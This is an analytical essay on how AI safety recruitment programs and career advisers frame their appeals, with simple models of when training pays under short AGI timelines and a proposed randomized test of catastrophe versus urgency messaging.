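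For autumn 2026, MATS changed "unaligned AI" to "powerful AI" while adding a biosecurity track. The new phrase covers dangers such as people using an obedient AI to make a pathogen. The announcement starts with the dates, the mentors' employers, the stipend and the new tracks, and says applying takes only one to two hours. MATS kept the new wording for winter 2027. Its latest web page, for summer 2027, starts with mentors, funding and a community for people who want to "reduce frontier AI risk", followed by MATS's figures on alumni and publications.

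### University groups and short timelines

CAISH's headline was blunter than anything in the BlueDot or MATS calls. CAISH supported it with test results, saying that AI systems had matched or surpassed human experts on well-defined tasks in coding, mathematics and science. It said "potentially within just years" on the condition that progress continued at its current pace. It also listed when AI might surpass human abilities as a question the program would discuss, so it treated the date as open. The rest of the page covers the network, the alumni's employers, and dinner or snacks at the workshops.

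MAIA, a student group at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, renamed the second unit of its introductory course in 2026. The unit was called "Transformative AI and Current Trajectory" in the spring and "Trends & Timelines" in the summer syllabus (*AI Safety Fundamentals*, 2026), but MAIA described its contents in exactly the same words both times. The new title makes the course sound more urgent, though the content may not have changed.

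Explicit dates and probabilities are easier to find in what organisers write for each other. In *The short timelines strategy for AI safety university groups* (2025), one organiser wrote that "fieldbuilding is on a deadline". The organiser argued that once AI can do 99% of today's fully remote jobs, it will also do alignment research, making human safety researchers largely obsolete. The post cited a forecast by Daniel Kokotajlo, an author of *AI 2027*, that gave a 50% chance of AI reaching this point by the end of 2027. The organiser concluded that groups should favour graduate students and skilled researchers who could contribute within two or three years. A commenter accepted the deadline but doubted this conclusion, arguing that newcomers with little experience have often produced some of the field's best work.

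Georgia Tech's AI Safety Initiative changed its plans for 2025–26 "partially due to timelines", according to *Lessons from a year of university AI safety field building*. Its organisers planned to build strong research teams with faculty mentors and to inform local industry leaders and politicians about advanced AI. They would spend less time training new undergraduates, who they thought would soon get the same skills elsewhere.

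An organiser at the University of Chicago disagreed. The organiser argued that a first research project can save a beginner about a year, but the whole route to a good AI safety organisation still takes three years or more, which is too slow if *AI 2027* is right. Student groups have much more influence if there are more than five years left, so the organiser thought it made sense for them to plan for that case. The organiser admitted to a bias, having always put a lower probability on short timelines than most organisers do. The Georgia Tech organisers replied that more than 95% of the new undergraduates who wanted to do research with them already had some exposure to it.

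The plan changed whom Georgia Tech's group spent its time on, but it is less clear whether it changed what the group told students. A group can believe that AGI is a few years away and still advertise a reading course in the usual way. The organisers' advice on outreach is about which channels to use. *Lessons from a year of university AI safety field building* reports that emails aimed at particular majors and degree levels gave the best return, followed by digital displays on campus and word of mouth.

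### Which appeals are most common?

The table sorts what six calls for applications offered, including the short syllabus that Ngo published with the announcement.

| Call | Size of harm | Shortness of time | Neglectedness | Ability to help | Career benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ngo, for early 2022 | Catastrophe, in week three | Four decades, in one reading | New field | A project of one's own | None |
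| SERI, summer 2022 | None | None | None | Obstacles are mostly practical | Mentors, grants, housing |
| BlueDot, five-day course, 2024 | None | AI moving fast | Growing need for people | Capable people can shape AI | Contacts, alumni employers |
| CAISH, early 2025 | Only a need for safety | "Within just years" | World needs more people | No AI background required | Network, alumni employers |
| MATS, summer 2026 | Unspecified risks | "Urgent" | "Talent-constrained" | Many backgrounds welcome | Stipend, mentors, alumni jobs |
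| BlueDot, AGI Strategy, 2026 | "Catastrophic harm" | Amodei's forecast | No serious plan at companies | Doubtful applicants should apply | Career launchpad, alumni employers |

Five of the six calls offer a career benefit, and all six discuss a newcomer's ability to help. Only two mention catastrophe outright. All four calls from 2024 onward suggest that time is short, usually in a remark about speed, so urgency is the more common framing here. But these six calls come from a handful of organisations, and a call is only the first thing a recruit reads. The readings for AGI Strategy have included the essay "AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined", as listed in BlueDot Impact's *Unit 3*. People who join because the course is free and well connected will still meet the case for catastrophe after they join.

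### A workshop for champion debaters

In August 2026, a workshop called Praxis brought competitive debaters to Lighthaven, a conference venue in Berkeley, for a weekend about AI safety. The organisers found the most successful debaters in competition records and invited them directly, with no application process.

One of them, Chanden Climaco, described the plan in *What 27 AI safety generalists are building this summer* (2026), a collection of project reports by residents of a program for field-builders. Forty debaters, including 20 national champions from 2009 to 2026, were coming to learn about "and, hopefully, be convinced by" the cause. The speakers were to come from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Coefficient Giving and the AI Futures Project, among others. The AI Futures Project wrote *AI 2027*, which was also part of the pre-reading. The organisers later helped interested participants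 apply to programs in the field.

In 2022, SERI asked for motivated people and tested their ability. Praxis chose people for their ability and hoped to motivate them, so unlike SERI, it needed to make the case for AI risk. *AI 2027* makes that case vividly and combines catastrophe with urgency. But it was only one of the readings, and champion debaters are practised at finding weak points in arguments. Climaco wrote before the event and could report only the hope of convincing them.

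Another workshop in the same collection used a different pitch to recruit experienced professionals. Seth Lifland and Jacob Brinton planned a free three-day event in September 2026 for people with backgrounds in areas such as law, finance, government and cybersecurity. They wrote that the field "urgently needs" such skills, which is a claim about unfilled jobs, not about when AGI will arrive. Their description focuses on what keeps these professionals out, such as a lack of contacts and the financial and reputational risk of changing careers. In response, they offered introductions, information about transition grants and continued support after the workshop.

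## Why would a short timeline change career advice?

Calls for applications rarely explain what a recruit should do differently if AGI is near. That reasoning appears mostly in career guides and in essays that people in the field write for each other.

The argument assumes that work on AI risk is useful only while people can still affect the outcome. That period may end around the time AGI arrives, either because AI systems then do the work better than people can, or because early decisions about very powerful systems become hard to reverse. A short timeline therefore leaves fewer useful years. A two-year master's degree uses up two of them and makes the rest more productive, so its benefit depends on how many remain after graduation. The shorter the timeline, the less valuable long training is compared with work someone can do now.

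In the May 2026 interview, Qureshi repeated a joke that Todd's new book, *80,000 Hours*, should have been called *8,000 Hours*, or four years of work at 2,000 hours a year.

### How many useful years are left?

People may still be able to help after AGI arrives, so its arrival date alone does not determine how many useful years someone has. In *Why AGI could be here soon and what you can do*, the 80,000 Hours primer that explained the focus on 2030, Todd wrote that AGI could arrive in three to five years. Todd expected unusually good opportunities to continue for another one to ten years after that, while AI sped up research and spread through the economy. The total is four to 15 years. Todd also told readers to prepare for the possibility that AGI doesn't happen, in which case there could be valuable work to do after 2040.

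Todd made the same point in *Your Biggest Lever*, a May 2026 interview on The Cognitive Revolution podcast. On this view, people should plan around when they will be able to do the most good. For someone working on AI, that is probably in the years just before and after AGI, though if the transition is slow, there might still be plenty to do 10 or 15 years later. Todd thought everyone should plan for at least the next five or ten years.

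*Policy career planning*, an essay from mid-2026, has a much shorter horizon. Its author thinks AI will probably be able to do all AI research and development in about four years, with around a 10% chance of this within one year. The essay treats the next one to four years as critical and the world after that as too strange to plan a career around. Todd's primer forecast AGI almost as soon. The two differ mainly over what happens after AGI arrives, so people with similar forecasts of its arrival can disagree by a decade about how long they have.

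### When does training pay?

Todd's primer calls it "probably a good deal" to spend a year becoming 30% more productive or influential than one would otherwise have been. A simple model shows how the value of that year depends on the time left.

Suppose someone has T useful years left and would produce one unit of useful work in each of them without training. If they train for a year, they produce nothing in that year and 1.3 units in each year after it. Training pays when

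1.3(T − 1) > T

which means that T must be more than about 4.3 years. The primer's range starts at four, so a year of training pays in nearly all of it. If the same 30% gain takes two years of training, the condition becomes 1.3(T − 2) > T, and T must be more than about 8.7 years. That is near the middle of the range, so the two-year option is a good deal for some people who accept the primer's forecast and a bad one for others. In general, k years of training for a proportional gain of g pay when T > k(1 + g)/g.

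Whether a year of training is worthwhile depends heavily on how much it raises someone's output. A year that doubles output is worthwhile if the person has more than two years left, while a year that adds 10% is worthwhile only if they have more than 11. Todd told The Cognitive Revolution that a year spent becoming 20% more productive would make up for the lost work after roughly four or five years, so it was worth doing even with a five-year horizon. By the formula, a 20% gain requires more than six years in all, one for training and five to make up the lost output. Over five years, the trained person produces 4.8 units and the untrained person five. The loss is small, and Todd added that many people can gain more than 20%, for example by retraining in machine learning or moving into policy.

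The gain from a year-long course is easy to overestimate, because people also learn and make contacts during a year of work. This is one reason Todd's primer recommends that people with work experience spend 20 to 200 hours reading and meeting people, and then apply for jobs. It advises those who don't get one to ask people in the field how to spend the next three to 12 months.

Nobody knows T, so a planner has to consider a range of values. Suppose two people each weigh three cases, in which they have three, eight or 20 useful years. The first assigns these cases probabilities of 30%, 40% and 30%, for a mean T of 10.1 years. The second assigns them 60%, 30% and 10%, for a mean of 6.2 years. The table shows how much useful work each can expect to do if either length of training brings a 30% gain.

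| Chances of 3, 8 and 20 years | Mean T | No training | One year | Two years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30%, 40%, 30% | 10.1 | 10.1 | 11.8 | 10.5 |
| 60%, 30%, 10% | 6.2 | 6.2 | 6.8 | 5.5 |

Both people should take a one-year course if there is one. If the only course takes two years, the first person should still enrol, but the second should go straight to work. They disagree only about how likely the possible outcomes are.

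The mean is the right average here because the amount of work is proportional to the time left, and because even the shortest case leaves time to finish the training. The median, which people quote more often, would mislead both people. The first person's median of eight years is just under the 8.7 needed for the two-year course, and the second's median of three years would rule out even the one-year course. Forecasts of AI usually have a long tail of late dates, which pulls the mean above the median. In *Should you marry her?*, a guide to deciding on marriage, the forecaster Ajeya Cotra put the expected length of a marriage that begins now at about ten years because of AI, although Cotra's median for AI that outperforms top human experts was only five or six years away.

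### When some years count for more

The model treats all years as equally valuable, which few people in the field believe. Todd's primer places the most pivotal moments around the time when companies or governments first deploy systems powerful enough to lock in a particular future, and advises readers to be in the best possible position by then. If late work counts for more, training becomes more attractive. If the final useful year is worth four ordinary ones, the two-year course is worthwhile when T is above about 5.7 years instead of 8.7, and even the second person, with a mean of 6.2, should take it.

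If early work counts for more, the opposite advice follows. The neglectedness argument is that one more person may make a bigger difference this year than in 2035, because the field should be larger by then. If the first year is worth two ordinary ones, the two-year course is worthwhile only when T is above 12 years, so neither person should take it.

The policy essay assumes that influence comes in bursts, and compares this to March 2020, when governments suddenly had to respond to COVID. Some of the people who mattered then had spent years writing plans for a pandemic. Others had no special preparation but were in the right place and reacted quickly. The comparison supports being ready and staying flexible, but it doesn't show that preparation is a waste of time. The essay nevertheless says that, given its assumptions, it would be "insane" to spend six years on a PhD before doing anything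 useful.

If ten years were left and a student spent six of them on a PhD, doing nothing useful in that time, the degree would have to raise their later output by 150% to make up for the lost years. But PhD students do research, and if theirs were half as useful as full-time work in the field, the required increase would be only 75%. How suitable the person and the project are could easily make that much difference. *Whether you should do a PhD doesn't depend much on timelines* similarly concludes that people should put more effort into working out whether a particular PhD suits them than into the effect of timelines, and shouldn't focus too much on median forecasts.

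The philosopher Toby Ord makes a broader case for slow projects in Forethought's *Broad Timelines*. Ord's median date for transformative AI, meaning AI powerful enough to take over the world if it had the wrong goals, is 2038, with an 80% range from three to 100 years away. Ord estimates that a book takes about five years to have a real effect and that there is about a one in five chance of transformative AI arriving sooner, so the book keeps about 80% of the value it would otherwise have had. Ord also takes into account that AI safety is likely to be more neglected now than later, and guesses that a person whose best option takes five to ten years to have an effect should still choose it about half the time.

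Ord supports this with personal experience. Giving What We Can, which Ord and MacAskill launched in 2009 to encourage people to donate part of their income, now has more than 10,000 members. Ord also hesitated to write *The Precipice*, a book about existential risk, for fear that AGI was too close, but the book has since inspired people who now work on those risks. These examples show that slow projects can be very successful, but Ord chose them because they succeeded, so they are weak evidence of how the average slow project turns out.

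A commenter on *Broad Timelines* agreed with many of Ord's points but thought most people should still focus on short timelines. The commenter put a 25% chance on AI fully automating its own research within two and a half years, and 50% within five. They argued that it is easier to plan for a world that resembles today's, that the danger is greater if AGI comes soon, and that work aimed at short timelines usually stays useful if timelines turn out to be long. They found that, in practice, work aimed at long timelines is less likely to be useful if timelines turn out to be short. The disagreement is only partly about dates, because someone could accept Ord's forecast and still prefer quick work if it does several times as much good as the same amount of work done later.

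*Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026), a self-described rough note from the research organisation Forethought, compares the value of help under different timelines. It estimates that preventing an AI takeover would be worth 30% to 50% more if AI research became fully automated by 2035 than by 2027, because society would have more time to handle the other dangers. Someone would therefore do more good by focusing on the short timeline only if they could reduce the risk of takeover by about one and a half times as much there. Forethought finds it plausible that experienced researchers and policymakers could do this, since they can start at once. Donors may do better to plan for 2035, because it is hard to spend tens of billions of dollars well in two years.

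### Is there still time to recruit others?

Field-building takes longer to have an effect than training oneself, because an organiser has to find people who then have to train. *Is the time crunch for AI Safety Movement Building now?* (Leong, June 2022) illustrates this with an imaginary local group. The founder takes two years to develop good programs and two more to expand them, then runs the group for five years. Members need five years to become capable researchers and then do five years of effective research, which brings the total to 19 years.

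Leong concluded that the critical time for field-building might come well before the critical time for research. Leong therefore advised people who might be good at field-building to start soon, and suggested that organisers of general effective altruism groups consider handing over to a successor and moving to AI safety.

The 19 years run until the last member finishes, so the first results would come sooner. If members join steadily once the group has expanded, they will have done half of their research by year 14, but only 2% by year ten. Most of the delay comes from the five years of preparation. Justis, a commenter, had the impression that many of the best safety researchers were productive almost immediately or after about a year. If preparation took one year instead of five, half of the research would be done by year ten. Leong's argument therefore depends heavily on whom a group recruits.

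Other readers drew different conclusions. Abby Hoskin asked whether someone worried about short timelines should move people from community building into alignment work. Leong replied that greater confidence in short timelines would make that more attractive, but put the chance of short timelines at only 25% to 70% and thought humanity might have its best chances of survival if timelines were longer. Thomas Woodside suggested that the critical time for recruiting undergraduates had already passed, and expected such recruiting not to matter at all if AGI was five years away. Outreach to executives, policymakers and established researchers would follow a different schedule, and Aaron Scher thought a competition for arguments aimed at researchers could be worth running even in the last five years before AGI.

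A student who joined a group in June 2022 has since had more than four years to train, and organisations in the field are still hiring. A group that treated the shortest forecasts as certain would have lost the benefit of that training. This doesn't prove Woodside wrong, since AGI could have come sooner.

The model of training also applies to an organiser's choice between organising and research. Suppose they spend one year organising, and their recruits need three more years before they are useful, roughly the delay that the University of Chicago organiser described. If the organiser has five useful years left, each recruit contributes one year of work. To make up for the lost year of research and add something beyond it, the organiser must recruit more than one person who is as productive as they are and would not otherwise have joined. If the organiser has ten years left, each recruit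 contributes six, so one such recruit for every six years of organising is enough. Recruitment can therefore still be worthwhile on a short timeline, but it has to bring in more people for each year spent organising.

A short timeline also leaves less time for a community's growth to compound. Forethought notes that the effective altruism community has historically grown by 10% to 25% a year. If that growth continues, the community will be 1.2 to 1.6 times as large in two years and 2.6 to 9.3 times as large in ten. Forethought therefore considers outreach to students much less valuable if AI research becomes fully automated by 2027 than if that happens in 2035 or 2045.

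One former organiser, who had started an AI safety club in college, came to regret much of the time they spent on it. The club took time from building skills and experience in direct work, which they believed had since done significantly more good. They advised other organisers to consider switching to direct work if their timelines were shortening and they could have an impact sooner that way. This is one person's judgement, and they can see the value of their direct work more easily than what the club's members went on to do.

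*The short timelines strategy for AI safety university groups* says that organisers' own careers have often been the most impactful to come out of these groups, so organisers who do valuable research should not give up research time to run more events. They can hold a reading group on papers they already wanted to read. But it also recommends that they train a successor and write down how the group works, because timelines could be longer than they think and a group is much easier to hand over than to revive.

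### Why should a student and a senior official do different things?

A student and a senior official can share a forecast and still need different advice, because they gain different amounts from delaying work to train. A four-year degree that triples a student's output raises their total output if they have more than six years left to do useful work, counting the time spent studying. For an official with 20 years of experience, a one-year course might add only 5%, so they would need more than 21 years for it to raise their total.

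In the May 2026 interview with 80,000 Hours, Todd suggested that someone who had spent ten years working their way up in government might be 10 or even 100 times as able to help as a new graduate. At the lower figure, a year of work in that later position does more good in expectation than a year now if there is more than a 10% chance that the work will still matter by then. An official who already has that influence gains little by waiting and risks acting too late. Todd therefore advised young people to lean towards somewhat longer timelines, and established people to concentrate on short ones if they wish.

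The difference one person can make also falls as others join the field. Todd described the best year to aim for as the point where a person's rising ability crosses the falling value of help. More exactly, waiting is worthwhile as long as the person's ability grows faster, in percentage terms, than the value of help declines. This usually makes the best year somewhat later than the shortest forecast. Todd still saw a case for much more urgency than there had been ten years earlier.

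The 80,000 Hours primer's advice by age follows the same pattern. It says people under 24 should typically focus on building career capital and people over 30 on using the skills they have, while those between 25 and 30 could do either. Most people early in their careers will need one to three years to build skills such as machine-learning engineering, cybersecurity, policy work or running an organisation, although some can go straight into a job or fellowship. Todd's rule of thumb is that two excellent years are probably better than four mediocre ones in a more relevant job, because they open up better opportunities. Age is only a rough guide to how much someone can still gain from training. A 40-year-old accountant who can already run a safety organisation's finances can apply now, but one who wants to do technical research may need as much training as a student.

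The gap between beginners and experts is also smaller in new subjects. The policy essay reports that many people have gone from knowing very little to being top experts in a narrow area within 12 months, because there was so little to read and nobody else had more than a few years' head start. It describes them as smart but not extraordinary, and suggests that many motivated people could do the same. It doesn't count those who tried and failed. Still, a student who finds such an area may not need the ten years that Todd's official spent advancing.

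### Planning for a wrong forecast

The second person in the worked example thinks having only three useful years is the most likely case, but still gives a 10% chance to having 20. If they drop out of a degree and AGI takes two decades, they will have saved perhaps two years and may spend the other 18 in weaker positions. The opposite mistake is to finish a long qualification just after the best opportunities have gone. A choice that works tolerably in every case can therefore be better than one that is ideal for the most likely case.

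In his primer, Todd advises everyone to make a backup plan, or to choose steps that leave them in a reasonable position if AGI comes much later or not at all. The skills he recommends are meant to help with AI risk and make people more employable in general. Readers who are unsure can try a job for three to 12 months and then reassess. If that fails, Todd suggests spending six to 18 months on something that improves their position or does some good.

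Todd proposes that people who can't decide whether to enter the field work in it for five years. Todd argues that AI will matter a great deal even if it falls short of AGI, and that most people could probably return to their old path. A software engineer who spends five years on AI safety can take machine-learning experience to almost any technology company. The argument is less convincing for a junior doctor halfway through specialist training, or for anyone who would have to spend their savings to switch. They could reduce the risk by taking leave instead of resigning, or by finding out before they quit whether an employer in the field would hire them.

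## Do warnings of catastrophe attract more applicants, or better ones?

No published test seems to answer this question. Organisations have counted views, compared advertising channels and asked the public which wordings they like. None appears to have given one group a warning of catastrophe and a similar group a different appeal, then compared how many in each applied or found jobs in the field.

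A message can also attract more applicants but fewer suitable ones. Suppose a fellowship emails 10,000 people about the risk of extinction and another 10,000 about the research they could do. The first email gets 2,000 clicks and 200 applications, 12 of them from people the fellowship would want to admit. The second gets 1,000 clicks and 100 applications, including 15 from people it would want. With the first email, the fellowship has to read 100 more applications and finds three fewer suitable people. These numbers are invented, and real results could show the opposite.

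### The reach of the *AI 2027* video

80,000 Hours' film about *AI 2027* had 5.1 million views by the 2025 review and 8.9 million by late December, though its makers had hoped for 15,000 to 50,000, according to Chana Messinger's *Retrospective and Learnings from AI in Context's First Two Videos* (2025). By spring 2026 it had passed 10 million, according to *Open position* (2026), an 80,000 Hours job advertisement for the video team.

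Messinger, who runs the video program, put the film's cost at about $160,000, including staff time. People had watched it for 1.4 million hours, which works out to about 11 cents an hour. The average viewer saw 29% of the film, or roughly ten minutes.

Messinger thought each of those hours of watching might be worth between a third and a three-hundredth of an hour spent reading the 80,000 Hours website. Viewers are less likely to be the people 80,000 Hours wants to reach, and they probably pay less attention, although more of them would never have found the organisation otherwise. On those assumptions, the equivalent of one hour's reading cost between 33 cents and $33. Messinger considered even $33 fairly cheap compared with 80,000 Hours' other programs.

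Neither figure shows whether anyone changed careers. Messinger wrote that the team had no good data on who was watching or whether the videos changed viewers' behaviour. When a commenter asked in January 2026 what the team was evaluating for, Messinger replied that it had no final measure yet and didn't know how much impact it was having, but hoped for more clarity within a quarter or two. When the team released its third film later in 2026, 80,000 Hours said it could have made the next steps clearer in the past and had built a new landing page for viewers. The announcement again gave view counts but no figures for advising calls or jobs.

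The film's 8.9 million views could have brought dozens of people into the field or almost none. If one view in 100,000 led someone into the field, the film would have produced 89 recruits at about $1,800 each, which would be very cheap. If the rate were one in ten million, it would probably have produced one recruit or none.

The team's second film was about a real incident in which Elon Musk's chatbot Grok called itself "MechaHitler". By December 2025 it had 2.7 million views, less than a third as many as the *AI 2027* film, which was about an imagined catastrophe. But its viewers watched more of it on average (35%) and were more likely to click "like". These differences may not be due to the subject matter, because the *AI 2027* film had been out three months longer and was the first from a new channel.

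There is better evidence that the scenario itself attracts viewers. Messinger noted that a BBC film about *AI 2027* was an outlier success, and that another YouTuber's video on the scenario did about eight times as well as that channel's average. A vivid story of catastrophe within a few years can clearly attract a large audience, although some of the appeal may come from its being a story. The team also used YouTube's tool to test titles and thumbnails against each other, and considered this crucial. Messinger's impression was that grabby words such as "dark reign" don't necessarily do better. These tests help a finished film attract viewers, but they can't show how it affects viewers' careers.

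### What $4.8 million of advertising bought

From the start of 2023 to mid-2025, 80,000 Hours spent $4.8 million on social media adverts and sponsored segments by YouTube creators. Its newsletter list doubled over the first two years, to about 560,000. The results generally met or exceeded its expectations, but in the second quarter of 2025 it analysed the adverts' impact and concluded that they weren't attracting particularly promising users as cheaply as it wanted. It cut its marketing budget from about $3 million in 2024 to about $1 million a year and moved its effort towards unpaid content, starting with video.

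In its update for late 2025, 80,000 Hours reported that subscriber growth had slowed and website visits had fallen, mainly because it had scaled back this marketing. It kept a small team for paid marketing and design, and its May 2026 strategy still included paid marketing, with the aim of increasing "impact-adjusted engagement", a measure that gives more weight to attention from people who seem likely to do a lot of good.

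This tested a marketing channel, not the effect of catastrophe framing. 80,000 Hours had made hundreds of adverts and nearly 200 short videos. It said it had learned a lot about which messages appeal to relevant audiences, but did not identify them in its review. The overall result would not show whether adverts about extinction did much better or much worse than adverts about a fulfilling career. For most of the period, 80,000 Hours was also promoting careers in a range of causes. It began experimenting with "AI-first" audiences only after its change of strategy in 2025.

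BlueDot Impact had a similar disappointment on a smaller scale. *Getting good people retrospective (AI Alignment March 2024)* (Jones, 2024) compared applicants to one round of BlueDot's alignment course by where they had heard about it. BlueDot accepted only 14% of applicants from LinkedIn adverts, the lowest rate for any source, and none of those it accepted submitted a high-quality project or earned a facilitator's recommendation. It accepted 58% of applicants from 80,000 Hours and 63% of those from LessWrong, a forum with a long history of discussing AI risk.

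Jones wanted to know which advert designs and messages had worked best, but the adverts had brought in too few promising people to tell. Preliminary figures for the next round suggested that BlueDot was doing at least ten times better per dollar on LinkedIn, so the earlier result may have had more to do with how BlueDot ran the adverts than with LinkedIn or the message.

A message that attracts many unsuitable applicants and a few excellent ones can be worth using if telling them apart takes little effort. BlueDot accepted only 15% of applicants who came from Rational Animations, a YouTube channel that makes animated films on subjects including AI risk. Of those it accepted, 45% missed at most one session, the best rate for any source, and some produced high-quality projects. Jones was happy to keep receiving these applications because BlueDot had made its screening more efficient.

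However, it is not easy to tell which applicants are better. Jones suspected that BlueDot accepted more people from 80,000 Hours and LessWrong partly because they already shared its way of thinking about AI safety. If so, applicants who have absorbed the warnings will tend to look better on the application form, whether or not they would do better work. The applicants BlueDot's reviewers rated highest were only slightly more likely than others to submit a high-quality project (14% against 12%). But a facilitator was about twice as likely to single them out, so the ratings had some predictive value.

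### Tests of AI risk messages

Researchers have tested AI risk messages more directly, but on the general public rather than potential recruits. Rethink Priorities, a research organisation that often works on effective altruism questions, compared two descriptions of the cause. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, looked for messages that would move people to political action. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, studied news headlines, and Noah Wilson ran a pilot experiment with educational material.

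| Test | Participants | What they saw | What they reported | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rethink Priorities | About 1,400 US adults | One of two descriptions of work on AI | How much they liked a movement for the cause | More controversial wordings generally less liked, across eight causes |
| Trippenbach and colleagues | 1,063 people in the US | 18 messages on six themes | Which would most move them to civic action | Jobs first, existential risk last |
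| Hoes and Gilardi | 10,800 people in three experiments | Headlines on catastrophe, present harms or benefits | Their concerns about AI | More concern about catastrophe, no less about present harms |
| Wilson | Respondents in a pilot | About three minutes of material on catastrophic risks | Change in their own concern | 79% more concerned, 21% much more |

The Rethink Priorities test comes closest to comparing frames. It randomly assigned respondents to one of two descriptions, with about 700 people seeing each. The moderate one was "Ensuring that advanced artificial intelligence is safe, through research and regulation". The other was about preventing threats from AI that "could threaten the extinction of humanity". On a seven-point scale, respondents rated a movement that promotes giving resources to the cause.

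Rethink Priorities found large gaps between the two wordings for factory farming and for the welfare of digital minds. It did not single out AI as having a large gap, but its samples were too small to detect any but fairly large differences. Only the moderate AI description mentioned research and regulation, so the two AI descriptions also differed in more than the mention of extinction. For pandemics, people equally liked a milder description and one that mentioned the possible destruction of humanity. Rethink Priorities suggested that COVID might have made such talk sound less alarmist.

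The existential-risk messages did worse in a test by Trippenbach and colleagues, in which each person answered 15 questions, each time picking the most and least compelling of four messages from a set of 18. They give three psychological reasons why warnings of extinction might fail. People avoid reminders of their own death, and they engage less with dangers unconnected to their own experience. They also underestimate exponential growth, so a scenario like *AI 2027*, in which progress keeps accelerating, can feel unrealistic. This last reason applies to urgency framing as much as to catastrophe framing.

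The method ranks messages against each other, so one theme had to come last even if all six would have moved people to act. Each theme had only three messages, so a single odd one can change the ranking. Mental health scored poorly largely because of one message in which someone says an AI therapist made them doubt what was real. Without it, the theme's average rose to zero, meaning people picked its messages as best and worst about equally often.

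For recruitment, the bigger problem is who took part. 80,000 Hours looks for people aged roughly 18 to 45 who are unusually able and open to thinking impartially about how to do good. If one person in 10,000 fits that description and might change careers, a sample of 1,063 has only about a 10% chance of including one. Existential risk did somewhat better among people aged 18 to 24, ranking fourth of the six themes. Trippenbach and colleagues also say that early warnings of mortal danger moved people already in AI safety to act, and suggest that these people are unusual in this respect. A message that works poorly for building a mass movement can therefore still be a good way to find a few hundred researchers.

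Hoes and Gilardi tested the common complaint that talk of extinction distracts people from the harm AI is doing now. They found no sign of this, although participants were much more worried about present harms throughout. That should reassure people who run courses covering both. Wilson's result is harder to interpret because participants described how their own views had changed, and people who have just read a warning may say they are more concerned because they think the researcher expects it. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) describes a survey at a Harvard book talk that avoided this by asking for people's views before and after the talk. But the audience had chosen to attend, and the survey asked how they judged the risk and how much priority it deserved, not what they planned to do.

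All these outcomes fall far short of a career change. Signing a petition takes a minute, while one unsuccessful applicant to MATS spent 22 hours on the application. A mortgage, a lack of relevant skills or a job they like can keep someone from changing careers even after they become much more concerned about AI. A machine-learning engineer, on the other hand, might take a well-paid safety job without becoming any more worried.

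Intuition is a poor substitute for testing. Rethink Priorities posted six questions on Manifold, a prediction market, to see whether people could predict its results on which ideas the public would like more. Traders favoured the wrong answer on four of the six. For example, they expected British adults to prefer "effective giving" to "AI safety", but the adults preferred AI safety. Rethink Priorities planned a more realistic test that would show people one version of an advert for effective altruism and measure their interest in joining a mailing list. That would be closer to recruitment, though joining a list is still much easier than changing jobs.

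### Why rising applications don't settle it

Applications for 80,000 Hours' advising calls rose about tenfold between 2020 and 2024, and programs such as BlueDot and MATS have used more urgent language since 2022. Too much else changed in those years to tell whether the language contributed to the rise.

ChatGPT can't account for most of the proportional growth in applications to 80,000 Hours, because they had already risen sixfold between 2020 and 2022. OpenAI released ChatGPT at the end of November 2022, and AI went from a specialist subject to something people used at work. 80,000 Hours was also growing quickly. Its yearly costs roughly doubled between 2021 and 2022 and passed $10 million in 2024, and its staff grew from about 15 to 37 over the four years. In 2023 it published a new edition of its career guide, with changes to its advice on career capital, career planning and avoiding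 harm. Newsletter sign-ups more than tripled the following month.

BlueDot's figures are also hard to attribute to a single cause. After it improved its website in early 2024, clicks from Google search rose by 174%. Jones thought the improvements were probably responsible, but noted that BlueDot was also running more courses and that interest in AI safety was growing generally. Fellowships that offer pay and housing attract people who couldn't afford to do the work for free, however the advert is worded. A shorter application form can also increase the number of applications, even if nobody is more interested in the work.

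Even after adjusting for budgets and stipends, it would be hard to isolate the effect of urgent language on applications. When a new AI model surprises people, programs have reason to write more urgently, and readers have reason to look for work in AI safety whatever the programs write. Urgent language and applications would then rise together even if the language had no effect. Programs also tend to change their wording and what they offer at the same time, as MATS did when it dropped the phrase "unaligned AI" and added a biosecurity track.

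Asking recruits what drew them in gives only weak evidence about the effect of warnings. Application forms usually ask where someone heard about a program, but not which argument persuaded them. In the 2024 survey of the effective altruism community, 59% of respondents named 80,000 Hours as important in getting them involved, but they could have been responding to its warnings, its job board or an adviser. People who have since taken a course may also misremember its arguments as their reason for applying.

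Future application totals will be even harder to compare with past ones. In *AI Uplift for Careers (Free 80,000 Hours Career advising without an application)*, Addison, Luca and colleagues (2026) announced a service that lets people discuss their careers with an AI straight away. If applications for calls with human advisers now fall, one reason may be that some people no longer need to apply.

### An experiment that could separate the frames

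A program could avoid these problems by randomly assigning the message each person receives. Everyone would then see the same news and the same offer, and apart from chance differences, the groups would differ only in the message.

To separate the effects of catastrophe and urgency, the program would need four versions of an email. One would describe how bad the outcome could be, another how little time may be left, a third both, and the fourth neither. All four would be about the same length and give the same pay, dates and description of the work. The program should write several emails of each kind, so that one clumsy sentence doesn't decide the result. It should make only claims it believes, which still leaves plenty of choice about emphasis.

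Email suits this better than ordinary online adverts, because advertising platforms tend to show each advert to the people most likely to respond to it, so two adverts can end up with different audiences. Messinger saw something similar with the *AI 2027* film, whose click-through rate rose as YouTube showed it to new viewers.

The program would follow everyone it had emailed and count how many clicked, applied, were accepted, completed the program and were working in AI safety two years later. It should divide each count by the number of people emailed, because the people who apply after a warning may differ from those who apply without one. Reviewers should score applications without knowing which email the person received. They should rely more on a work test than on essays about motivation, since someone who has just read about extinction may repeat the argument in their essay.

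The main obstacle is the number of people needed. To have an 80% chance of detecting a change from a rate of p₁ to a rate of p₂, at the usual 5% significance level, each group needs about

7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

people. If 1% of recipients normally apply, detecting a rise to 1.2% takes about 43,000 people per group. Jobs are much rarer. Suppose 5% of applicants get a place and half of those are working in the field two years later, so that 25 of every 100,000 people emailed end up in a job. Detecting a doubling of that rate takes about 94,000 people per group, and detecting a 20% rise takes about 1.7 million.

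80,000 Hours' newsletter is large enough for part of this. Half of its roughly 560,000 subscribers would get an email that mentions catastrophe and half would get one that does not, regardless of how the email treats urgency. On the same assumptions, the experiment could detect an increase of a little over 50%, from about 70 people in jobs to about 107. To detect smaller effects, several organisations would have to run the same test and pool their results.

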